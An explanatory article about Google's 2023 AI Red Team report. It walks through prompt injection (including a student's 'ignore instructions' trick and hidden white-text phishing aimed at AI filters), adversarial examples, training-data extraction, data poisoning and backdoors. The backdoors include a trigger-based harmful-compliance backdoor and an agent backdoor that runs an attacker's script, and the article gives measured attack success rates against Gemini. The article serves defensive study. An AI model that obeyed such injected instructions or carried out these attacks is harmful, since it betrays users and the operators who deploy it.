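# Google's First AI Red Team Report, July 2023

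## What did Google publish in July 2023, and what does its AI Red Team do?

A red team plays a realistic attacker against its own organisation to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Google has had one since 2010, when some of its engineers started it as a "20% project", outside their ordinary duties, according to Google's profile of the team. In July 2023 Google gave its first public account of a second, more specialised group, the AI Red Team, which attacks Google products that use artificial intelligence. The account is a report of just over twenty pages by Daniel Fabian and Jacob Crisp (2023), *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems*. Fabian headed Google's red teams, and Crisp was the company's global head of strategic response.

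Fabian announced the report on 19 July in a blog post, *Google's AI Red Team* (2023). Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's chief information security officer, wrote in *The Prompt* (2023) that Google released its first AI Red Team report that same day at the Aspen Security Forum, a meeting of security specialists from government and business.

Fabian and Crisp first explain what red teaming is and introduce the team. Most of the report covers six classes of attack: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration (stealing a model). Security specialists call such patterns of attacker behaviour "tactics, techniques and procedures", or TTPs. The report briefly defines each class and gives two worked examples, describing the attack and its impact separately. It ends with a section on cooperation with ordinary red teams and a page of lessons.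 The report is meant for other organisations that build or use AI, and requires no mathematics. In the announcement, Google recommended that every organisation run regular red team exercises to protect critical AI deployments in large public systems.

The report came a month after Google published the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), its set of principles for securing AI systems, in June 2023. SAIF has six elements. An organisation should extend its existing security foundations to AI, include AI in its threat detection and response, and automate its defences. It should also keep controls consistent across its platforms, test and adjust those controls continually, and judge an AI system's risks within the business process it serves. The original text had only one sentence on red teaming, under the fifth element, which covers testing, and Fabian and Crisp expanded that sentence into a full report.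 Google had already named four of their six attack classes as risks in the SAIF launch: model theft, data poisoning, prompt injection and the extraction of confidential training data. The report added backdoors and adversarial examples.

The report's main premise, that the security practices for ordinary software matter just as much for AI, also comes from SAIF. Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. They also expected new kinds of attack, which the AI Red Team exists mainly to study.

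### Red teaming and adversarial testing

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red teaming to the war games of the Prussian military in the early nineteenth century. Fabian and Crisp, quoting the writer Micah Zenko, date the name to the Cold War, in the early 1960s, when the Pentagon used simulations developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to evaluate strategic decisions. In a typical exercise, a blue team representing the United States defended against a red team representing the Soviet Union.

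Computer security later borrowed the method and the colours. In June 1997, for instance, the US National Security Agency acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. In a company today, the red team tries to break in, and the blue team, the staff who defend the network, tries to detect and stop the attack. Google's general Red Team imitates government hackers, politically motivated "hacktivists", individual criminals and malicious insiders, copying their motives, tools and methods. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is best treated as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Google had already organised its work this way in 2023, with Fabian in charge of both the general Red Team and the AI Red Team.

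In AI, "red teaming" has come to refer to several different activities, and Fabian and Crisp distinguish two of them. They use "red teaming" for an end-to-end simulation in which the team plays an attacker pursuing a specific goal in a specific scenario. "Adversarial testing" is narrower and suits the individual parts of a complex system. With a large language model, it often means looking for specific prompts that produce undesirable output.

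Google staff gave examples of adversarial testing and red teaming at DEF CON 31, a hacker conference held in August 2023. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, the slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, gives prompting a model for toxic or biased text as an example of adversarial testing. Its red teaming example is a crime group that carries out coordinated attacks to get past an abuse filter built on machine learning. The adversarial tester is finished once the model produces the bad output. The crime group needs to gain something from its attack, so the red team must also find out whether getting past the filter would achieve that and whether anyone at Google would notice.

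Fabian and Crisp assign adversarial testing to the engineers who build a product, and they want red teaming, done by other people, to supplement it. Brunner and colleagues match the method to the system. They say a classic red team may be enough when a company offers a model through a programming interface. While a model is still in development, its infrastructure and supply chain need classic red teaming, and the model itself needs adversarial testing. A product with a model built into it needs all of this work together.

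Most of the industry did not keep to this distinction. *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models* (Shrivastava, 2023), published in Forbes, described OpenAI's "red team" of about 50 outside experts, who typed prompts into models before release to see what harmful text came back. Under Google's definition, that is adversarial testing. Google was not strict about the distinction either. Shrivastava reported that Google's AI Red Team checked the chatbot Bard for offensive content before the company added features such as new languages, and Fabian's announcement mentions "content abuse red teaming" by the company's Trust and Safety staff. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a company has "red-teamed" a model unless the company explains what its testers did.

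### The team and its goals

Fabian and Crisp give the team one mission, to simulate attackers who target AI deployments, and four goals. The first is to assess how a simulated attack would affect users and products, and to look for ways to make them more resilient. The second is to test new AI detection and prevention features in Google's core systems and learn how an attacker might bypass them. The third is to use its results to improve detection, so that the company notices attacks early, and to let defenders rehearse their response. The fourth is to help developers understand the risks of the AI they incorporate, and to argue within the company for security spending where the risk justifies it.

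Google calls red teaming "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox". A safe deployment also needs penetration testing (a search for exploitable holes in a given system), the tracking and repair of known flaws, quality assurance, security audits and a secure development process. A red team exercise follows one attacker along one route, and a team's failure to get in does not show that nobody else could.

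It is unclear when Google formed the team. Fabian and Crisp give no date. ZDNET's *Hacking AI*, published soon after the report and drawing on an interview Fabian gave to The Register, put the founding about a year and a half earlier, in early 2022. Shrivastava, who also spoke to Fabian, wrote on 1 September 2023 that Google had set up the team "earlier this year". SecurityWeek's *Google Creates Red Team to Test Attacks Against AI Systems* described the team as new in July, but it seems to have confused the announcement with the founding, since Fabian and Crisp refer to exercises the team had already carried out. They also say that earlier engagements helped to anticipate attacks that had since appeared, which fits 2022 better but does not rule out early 2023.

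An earlier use of the name "AI red team" adds to the confusion. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to “stress test” their systems* (June 2022) applied it to ProFair, a programme in Google's Responsible Innovation team that tested products for fairness, for example whether an image classifier worked equally well across skin tones. ProFair had a different job from Fabian's group.

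### How an exercise runs

The report gives little detail on method. Fabian gave more in an August 2023 interview, Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team*. The DEF CON slides and a later Google article add to his account.

An exercise begins with a scenario that sets out who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. To keep the scenario realistic, the team draws on threat intelligence (information about what actual attackers are doing) from Google's Mandiant and Threat Analysis Group, and on research into new attacks at Google DeepMind. Fabian told Help Net Security that threat intelligence for AI was "still a bit scarce", and that the team added its own view of what attackers might target in future. In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) still described real-world attacks on AI as rare in March 2026, and gave this as a reason why red teaming is so valuable. But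 the rarity also means that the team has had to invent part of its adversary, and it can't check that part against a record of real attacks.

Next the team works out how such an attacker would reach the goal. Brunner and colleagues assume that attackers act "rationally and economically", so the team looks for the route that takes the fewest resources, which may not involve the AI at all. This step differs most from ordinary red teaming. A hacker who spots a likely hole in conventional software can usually start exploiting it at once. With machine learning, Fabian said, the team often has to do more research first, because an attack that exists in theory may never have been tried on a working product. Fabian and Crisp likewise note that many attacks in the academic literature work only under laboratory conditions, while others look harmless against an isolated model but become catastrophic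 once that model is in a product with access to sensitive data.

A single attack rarely achieves a realistic goal, so the team chains several together. Fabian gave Help Net Security a fictional example. The traditional red team compromises an employee with a plasma globe, a trick featured in Google's video series *Hacking Google*, to get into the company's internal systems. The AI Red Team then plants a backdoor in a machine learning model. Fabian said that people who can both break into a network and poison a model are hard to find, but a company can pair people who each do one of these things. This explains why Google has two teams.

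Afterwards the team writes an "attack narrative", which tells the story of the attack from the adversary's first move to the final damage. Its readers are the staff who own the targeted system, the detection and response teams, and Google's leadership. Brunner and colleagues list "storytellers" among the roles of a red team because, they say, a good narrative ties a security risk to its effect on the business. Fabian said that these stories bring more visibility and investment to the safety of machine learning. Google then applies the lessons to other products that could benefit. Where a problem has no simple fix, the team works on it with the company's researchers. Fabian added that Google does not launch a feature that it cannot launch safely, but he gave no example.

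Fabian and Rosenblatt set out the rules of engagement. The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. It may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. It also may not access real customer data, even when it finds a flaw that would let it, so it creates synthetic accounts and attacks those. The team must keep a detailed log of everything it does, as an audit trail that protects both live systems and the red teamers. The log lets the blue team tell an exercise from a real intrusion, and afterward the two sides compare it with what the defenders detected and missed.

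These rules make the simulations less realistic, since a team simulating a criminal group cannot, for example, bribe an engineer as a real group could. Google accepted this limitation in its earlier profile of the general Red Team, writing that safety may mean giving up realistic simulation in favour of documenting each action.

Until recently, people carried out red team exercises by hand, but this is changing. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, August 2026) advises red teams to build an AI agent that attacks as a criminal's agent would, because such an agent may reach its goal before a human analyst has read the first alert. It suggests automating one piece of a manual exercise at a time, such as reconnaissance or movement between machines, and then joining the pieces under a coordinating program.

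### What the report leaves out

The 2023 report gives twelve worked examples. Eleven are made-up situations, including a phishing email with hidden white text and a student who trains an essay grader to reward the word "Serendipity". Some of these are backed by published research. The twelfth retells an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered personal details from a language model. None of the examples comes from the AI Red Team's own exercises. The report comes closest to describing a real incident when it remarks that models were already being stolen, and the online version links that remark to press coverage of a leaked Meta model.

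Fabian and Crisp do not describe a single exercise or name a flaw that the team found in a Google product. They do not say how many exercises the team ran, how many findings it made, or how often attacks succeeded or defenders caught them. They write that "early indications" show that investment in this work is "highly successful", but readers cannot check this. Nor do they explain how they chose their six classes, beyond citing threat intelligence and Google's experience of building AI. The report is guidance on what to test, and outsiders cannot use it as a post-mortem or to judge how well Google's products stood up. Some of the silence was policy. When Help Net Security asked how the two teams worked together, Fabian replied that they could not speak about specific exercises and told the plasma globe story instead.

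## How do attacks through a model's inputs work, and what has happened to them since?

Prompt attacks, adversarial examples and training data extraction all work on a finished model and require no access to a company's internal systems. The attacker only has to get input to the model, by typing into a form, uploading a photo or emailing someone whose software will read the message.

### Prompt attacks

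A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. Developers build products on such models by writing most of the prompt in advance and leaving a gap for the user's input. Fabian and Crisp give the example of a grammar checker for an English class. The developer's prompt tells the model that it is an English professor and shows it six sample sentences, each labeled "correct" or "incorrect". The software then adds a student's sentence, and the model supplies the label.

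A smart student adds a few words to the sentence, telling the model to ignore its instructions and answer "correct". The developer meant everything in the gap to be graded, but the model receives the role, the samples, the sentence and the student's request as one continuous text, and the request looks like any other instruction in plain English.

Conventional software can prevent the equivalent problem in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the data never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. The developer can put markers around the student's sentence and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the markers and the warning are only more text in the same prompt. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that models "do not perfectly distinguish" instructions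 from data. Training can make a model more likely to ignore the student's instruction, but it can't guarantee that it will.

The student's trick is a direct prompt injection, because the attacker is the person using the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or email that a model later reads on someone else's behalf. Greshake and colleagues tested the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser and found that text on a web page could steer the chatbot even when the user couldn't see it. They compared a model processing retrieved text to a computer running arbitrary code. They also pointed out that an attacker could email instructions to an automated spam detector.

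Fabian and Crisp link to that paper, and their other example works in much the same way. A webmail service asks a language model to label each incoming email "phishing" or "legitimate". A phisher adds a paragraph to an email, in white text on a white background, with an instruction to choose "legitimate". The phisher doesn't need to know how the filter works, and loses nothing if the trick fails, since the victim can't see the paragraph.

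### Hidden text in real email

Two years later, in August 2025, an analyst examined a phishing email that closely matched this scenario. It warned Gmail users that their password was about to expire, and it contained hidden text that seemed to be addressed to an AI system. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, described the target as automated security analysis, and Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* described an attempt to manipulate AI-based defences. This is good evidence that a phisher tried this attack, but not that it worked.

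Other attacks target assistants that summarise a user's email. In July 2025 a researcher demonstrated that white-on-white text in an email could make Gemini, Google's assistant, add a false security alert to its summary that looked as if it came from Google, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025). The security company Barracuda has since described a real campaign, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026). The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. If the reader overlooked it, hidden instructions could lead an AI assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

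Attackers also hide text in email to get past keyword filters, so a large count of hidden text may include few prompt attacks. Microsoft's security staff searched for invisible characters that attackers use to hide instructions from people but not from models. Their detections rose from roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). But the characters were mostly there to break up words such as "funding" so that the filters would miss them. Microsoft's own account, *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), presents this as a prompt injection technique that phishers have taken up.

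Barracuda also counted more than a million phishing attacks that used "text salting", according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). In these attacks, the phisher hides large amounts of harmless text in an email to mislead filters, including those that use AI. The hidden text dilutes the suspicious content and contains no instructions for the model. Fabian and Crisp were right that phishers would write invisible text for machines, and a few have addressed instructions to AI systems, but most of the hidden text in these counts serves the older purpose of getting past filters by dilution.

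### How well the defences hold

Google DeepMind has measured how easily an attacker can get Gemini to leak a user's private information. Shi and colleagues set up fictitious conversations in which a user mentioned a private detail, such as a passport number, and then asked for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded only if Gemini used its email function to send the detail to the attacker. In a second version, the attacker shared a calendar event and tried to get Gemini to copy the detail into the event's description.

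Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes three programs that write malicious messages and repeatedly revise them according to how well they work. Two, TAP and Actor Critic, search for persuasive wording in ordinary language, while the third, Beam Search, adds random fragments of text. The attacker does not know what the user said earlier, so a single message has to work across many conversations.

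At least one of the three programs found a message that worked in over 70% of test conversations with an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, whatever the private detail or function. Creating a highly successful message cost less than $10. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with the response the model should have given. When Shi and colleagues replayed attacks written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

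That result was misleading, because a real attacker would adapt to the new model. The team therefore ran the three programs again, against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the best message from each program extracted a passport number.

| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
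| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated attacks that relied on random text but did much less against attacks written in ordinary language. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, which may help explain why TAP still succeeded so often against the calendar function. Shi and colleagues also found that Gemini had become much more capable since early 2024 without a similar gain in resistance, and that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

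Combining defences worked better. When the team also followed the untrusted text with a reminder not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. A drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to pass on private information. The team also suspected that the reminder suited their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call, and might do worse against longer attacks. All these figures are for the model alone, whereas Google's products surround it with further protections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that other published defences have had similar trouble with attackers who adapt.

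Google now protects Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products with several layers of defense, which Gavish (2026) describes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Some are fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up web links and restricting which tools the model may use in sequence. Others are separate models that look for attacks, and Google also continues to train Gemini itself. The fixed rules matter most when the other layers fail, because they can still limit the damage.

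To keep these layers current, Google collects new attacks from human red teams, automated red teaming, its bug bounty and public disclosures. It generates variants of each attack, retrains its defences on some of the variants and tests them on the rest. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. He reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the finished products have improved on the 2025 figures.

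### Adversarial examples

Shi and colleagues trace Gemini's weakness to adversarial examples, which researchers had studied for a decade before the 2023 report. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that cause a model to misread it. Fabian and Crisp mention a photo that clearly shows a dog but a model labels a cat, and a speech recording that a model transcribes as entirely different words.

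The report names one way of making them, the fast gradient sign method. Three Google researchers, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it with a short formula:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, such as the brightness values of a picture, and x' is the altered one. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising each input value would increase or decrease the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every input value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss.

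A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a filter examines pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 input values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and blocks the picture if the score is above zero. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, in both cases by ε = 0.03, or about eight steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.92. A picture that scored 0.5 now scores about −0.42, and the filter lets it through.

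Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel out. The attack works because all its changes move the score in the same direction, so its effect grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays just as small.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Researchers agree that the attack works but still dispute whether near-linearity explains why. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were more nonlinear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, and presented this as a refutation of the linear explanation. *Adversarial Examples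 in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) was more favourable to that explanation, which fits with adversarial examples being common and easy to find.

Computing the gradient requires a copy of the model. In the report's first example, the attacker has one because the model is open source. A website uses the model to recognise celebrities in users' photos for its gallery, and the attacker alters a selfie until the site adds it. In the second example, a social network keeps its image filter private, so the attacker uses a substitute model to alter photos and uploads them one after another until one gets past the real filter.

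Changes that fool one model can also fool another because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar things. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the effect of a change depends on its direction and not on the exact point it reaches, so a change that fools one model has a fair chance of fooling another with similar weights. They tested this by giving a simple linear classifier the examples they had made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, their answers matched 84.6% of the time. Examples made on one network fooled a specially hardened one only 19.6% of the time, but an attacker with unlimited uploads needs only one success.

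The report's two examples use the same method but cause very different harm. A stranger in a celebrity gallery is a nuisance, while a social network that relies on its filter may show prohibited images to children. Fabian and Crisp conclude that the impact can range from negligible to critical and "depends entirely on the use case".

Training models on the attacks is still the main defence. In 2014 it cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still highly confident when it was wrong. Google used the same idea to train Gemini 2.5, and it helped most against attacks the team already knew. Shi and colleagues describe an academic consensus that training alone can't fully remove the weakness, and note that formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

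### Training data extraction

Language models can also memorise passages from their training text, and an attacker may be able to extract them word for word. Fabian and Crisp imagine a model trained on people's emails so that it can finish their sentences. An attacker types the start of a sentence about why John Doe has missed a lot of work lately and lets the model complete it. If John had emailed friends about looking for a new job, the model might reveal that.

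The attacker in this example cannot tell from the completion alone whether the model memorized it or guessed it, because a job interview is a plausible reason for anyone's absence. The report does not discuss this problem. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), the study behind the report's other example, had to deal with it on a large scale.

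They attacked GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web text. They first had it generate 600,000 samples, 200,000 by each of three methods. One method gave the model no prompt, another made its early word choices more random, and the third prompted it with a few words from the internet. Nearly all the output was invented text, so the team needed a way to find the memorised passages.

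To find memorised samples, the team used membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data. The basic measure is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts a text well. Memorised text usually has low perplexity, but so does counting from 1 to 100 or repeating the same phrase. With the team's first method of generating text, only 9 of the 100 samples they inspected for low perplexity were memorised.

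The better filters compared GPT-2's perplexity on a text with a second measure, such as the perplexity of a smaller version of the model or how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the text. Repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress, so the comparison with compression filters it out. If GPT-2 easily predicts a random-looking string that the program can barely compress, the string was probably in the model's training data.

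The team applied six such filters to the output of each generation method, which made 18 combinations, and picked 100 samples from each. They searched for these 1,800 candidates online and had OpenAI check them against the training data. About a third of the candidates (604) were memorised, and for the best combination the share was 67%. The memorised passages included news, computer code and contact details for 16 private individuals.

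Fabian and Crisp write that Carlini and colleagues recovered the name, address, email address, phone number and fax number of "several individuals", although the data was "only mentioned once" in training. Carlini and colleagues' paper does not support this. It describes that full set of details for one person, and says that it appeared in a few documents. The paper also claims that GPT-2 memorised some passages found in just one document, but a passage can occur many times within a document. The nine random strings it lists as examples each occurred between 10 and 311 times in a single document. OpenAI had also trained GPT-2 on the whole dataset about 12 times, so the model processed even the rarest of these strings about 120 times.

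Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* had already said in 2020 that when personal information came from a single document, that document usually contained it several times.

The mistake matters because removing duplicates from the training data would do little good if one mention were enough. In a test with web links repeated within one document, the full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended removing repeated text, including repeats within a document, though they warned that this would not prevent every leak. The report instead mentions differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model. This method offers stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate and slower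 to train.

Later work has shown that models other than GPT-2 can also leak their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) extracted gigabytes of training text from models including Pythia, LLaMA and ChatGPT, without knowing beforehand what the training data contained. ChatGPT's training as an assistant had made it less likely to recite such text, but the team found a way to make it do so.

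*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises later measurements, which found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of repetitions and the amount of surrounding text the attacker supplies. In the John Doe example, an attacker who already knows part of an email therefore has a better chance of getting the rest. Carlini and colleagues had collected whatever GPT-2 revealed, without trying to learn about a chosen person.

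## How can an attacker corrupt or steal a model, and was the report right about the danger?

Data poisoning, backdooring and exfiltration are attacks on the model itself. Data poisoning alters the text or images that a developer will train on. Backdooring changes the finished model, either its weights (the numbers learned in training) or the file that stores it. Exfiltration copies the model without changing it. Anyone can try to poison training data by publishing a web page, but altering or copying a company's model file usually takes an insider or a break-in.

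### Poisoned training data

Fabian and Crisp illustrate poisoning with a company that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a narrow task) to grade student essays. An attacker gets into the fine-tuning data and adds the word "Serendipity" to every essay with the best grade. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to predict the grades better, and the planted word predicts a top grade more reliably than clear argument does. The model therefore learns to rely on the word and later gives a high grade to a weak essay that contains it. A person checking the data might not notice the attack, because every essay still has the grade it deserves.

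In the report's other example, the attacker needs no access to the company. The attacker wants a language model trained on articles from across the internet to produce favorable text about a politician, so they buy expired web domains that once had pages about the politician and make those pages more positive. Fabian and Crisp add that, according to recent research, an attacker needs to control only 0.01% of a dataset to poison a model.

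The report cites *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied ten image datasets. Each dataset is a list of web addresses with a caption or name for each image, and anyone training on it downloads the images from those addresses. If a domain on the list has expired, an attacker can buy it and replace the images, while the captions stay the same. At August 2022 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images.

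Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned no data. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used this attack, and found none.

The $60 bought control of 0.01% of the data, but the paper did not show that an attacker needs that much. The 0.01% threshold came from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which attacked models trained to match images to captions on datasets of 3 million and 15 million images. When Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on LAION-400M on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. That was enough to make the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen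 image as unsafe over 90% of the time.

In a dataset of 3 million images, 0.01% is 300 images. The dataset in the simulation was more than 100 times larger, yet 1,000 images were enough. The two attacks differed in their details, but the report's source already gave reason to doubt that an attacker's work grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the report's politician example, because the models involved did not generate text. The paper's other attack is closer to that example. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule, and developers train language models on them. An attacker can edit an article just before Wikipedia copies it, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers undo it on the live site minutes later.

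Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every image, so that downloaders can reject any that have changed. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets agreed. But the check also rejects images that their owners have merely resized or re-encoded. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed noticeably, and none of the changes the team sampled looked malicious.

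### A number of documents instead of a percentage

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute directly tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

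The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of clean text, to check whether the amount mattered for a model of a given size. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

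The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising the perplexity (unpredictability) of the output after the trigger by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the report's 0.01% can be converted into a number of documents for each of these models.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents at 0.01% | Documents that sufficed |
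|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 700 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 2,400 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 8,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 15,500 | 250 |

For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, so the report's percentage was about 60 times too high. The percentage also implied that larger models are harder to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of poisoned documents by more clean text. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the essay grader example. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

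These results concern simple behaviour, mostly measured right after training on the poisoned text. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the dataset, and that someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model.

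### Would the politician's attacker succeed?

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text reaches the training data. Their attacker posts comments on other people's web pages instead of buying domains. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the training text for language models, and simulated each step. Of those pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

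The team then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which is very close to favouring a politician. When exactly 0.01% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company in 71.2% of comparisons, against 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. After ordinary instruction training, the gap nearly closed, to 54.6% against 51.3%. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias through that training, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Graf and colleagues' results give the report's example some support for models before instruction training, but suggest that much of the effect would be gone by the time the public used the chatbot.

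The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, may already be trying this on a large scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the network's content in Common Crawl, and signs that language models had absorbed some of it. But in a small study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found little evidence that Russian actors had manipulated chatbots this way. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly where better information is missing. Both findings can be true, since a page can be in an archive without influencing a model much, and a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on.

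### Backdoors in the file and in the weights

Fabian and Crisp reuse the essay grader to explain backdoors. This time the developers have forgotten to restrict access to the model, and a student fine-tunes it for a few more rounds so that it gives the best grade to any essay containing "Serendipity". The result is the same as with poisoned data, but inspecting the company's training data would not reveal the backdoor, because the student used their own.

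The report describes a different attack under the same heading. Some file formats for models can store instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions when it loads the file. For example, an attacker can upload a model advertised as rating the photos on your hard drive for beauty, and anyone who opens it also installs malware. The model may still rate photos well, because the attack does not depend on what it has learned. A format that cannot store instructions may still be unsafe if the software that reads it has a memory bug that a malformed file can exploit.

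Fabian and Crisp conclude that a model is effectively "code" and needs the same protection as the rest of a company's software supply chain. Model files that contain instructions are literally code. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, with hidden code that connected the user's computer to an attacker's. The repository's scanner had not flagged them. They looked more like a test of the method than a campaign, so they show that the attack was possible, but not that it had harmed many people.

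The comparison with code fits weights less closely. Weights are only numbers, and in 2023 a backdoor in them mostly led to wrong answers, such as "SAFE" from an abuse filter whenever the trigger appeared. The comparison fits better now that AI agents run the commands a model writes.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted such a command through training data alone. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that work in a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, a fixed command in the weights gives lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

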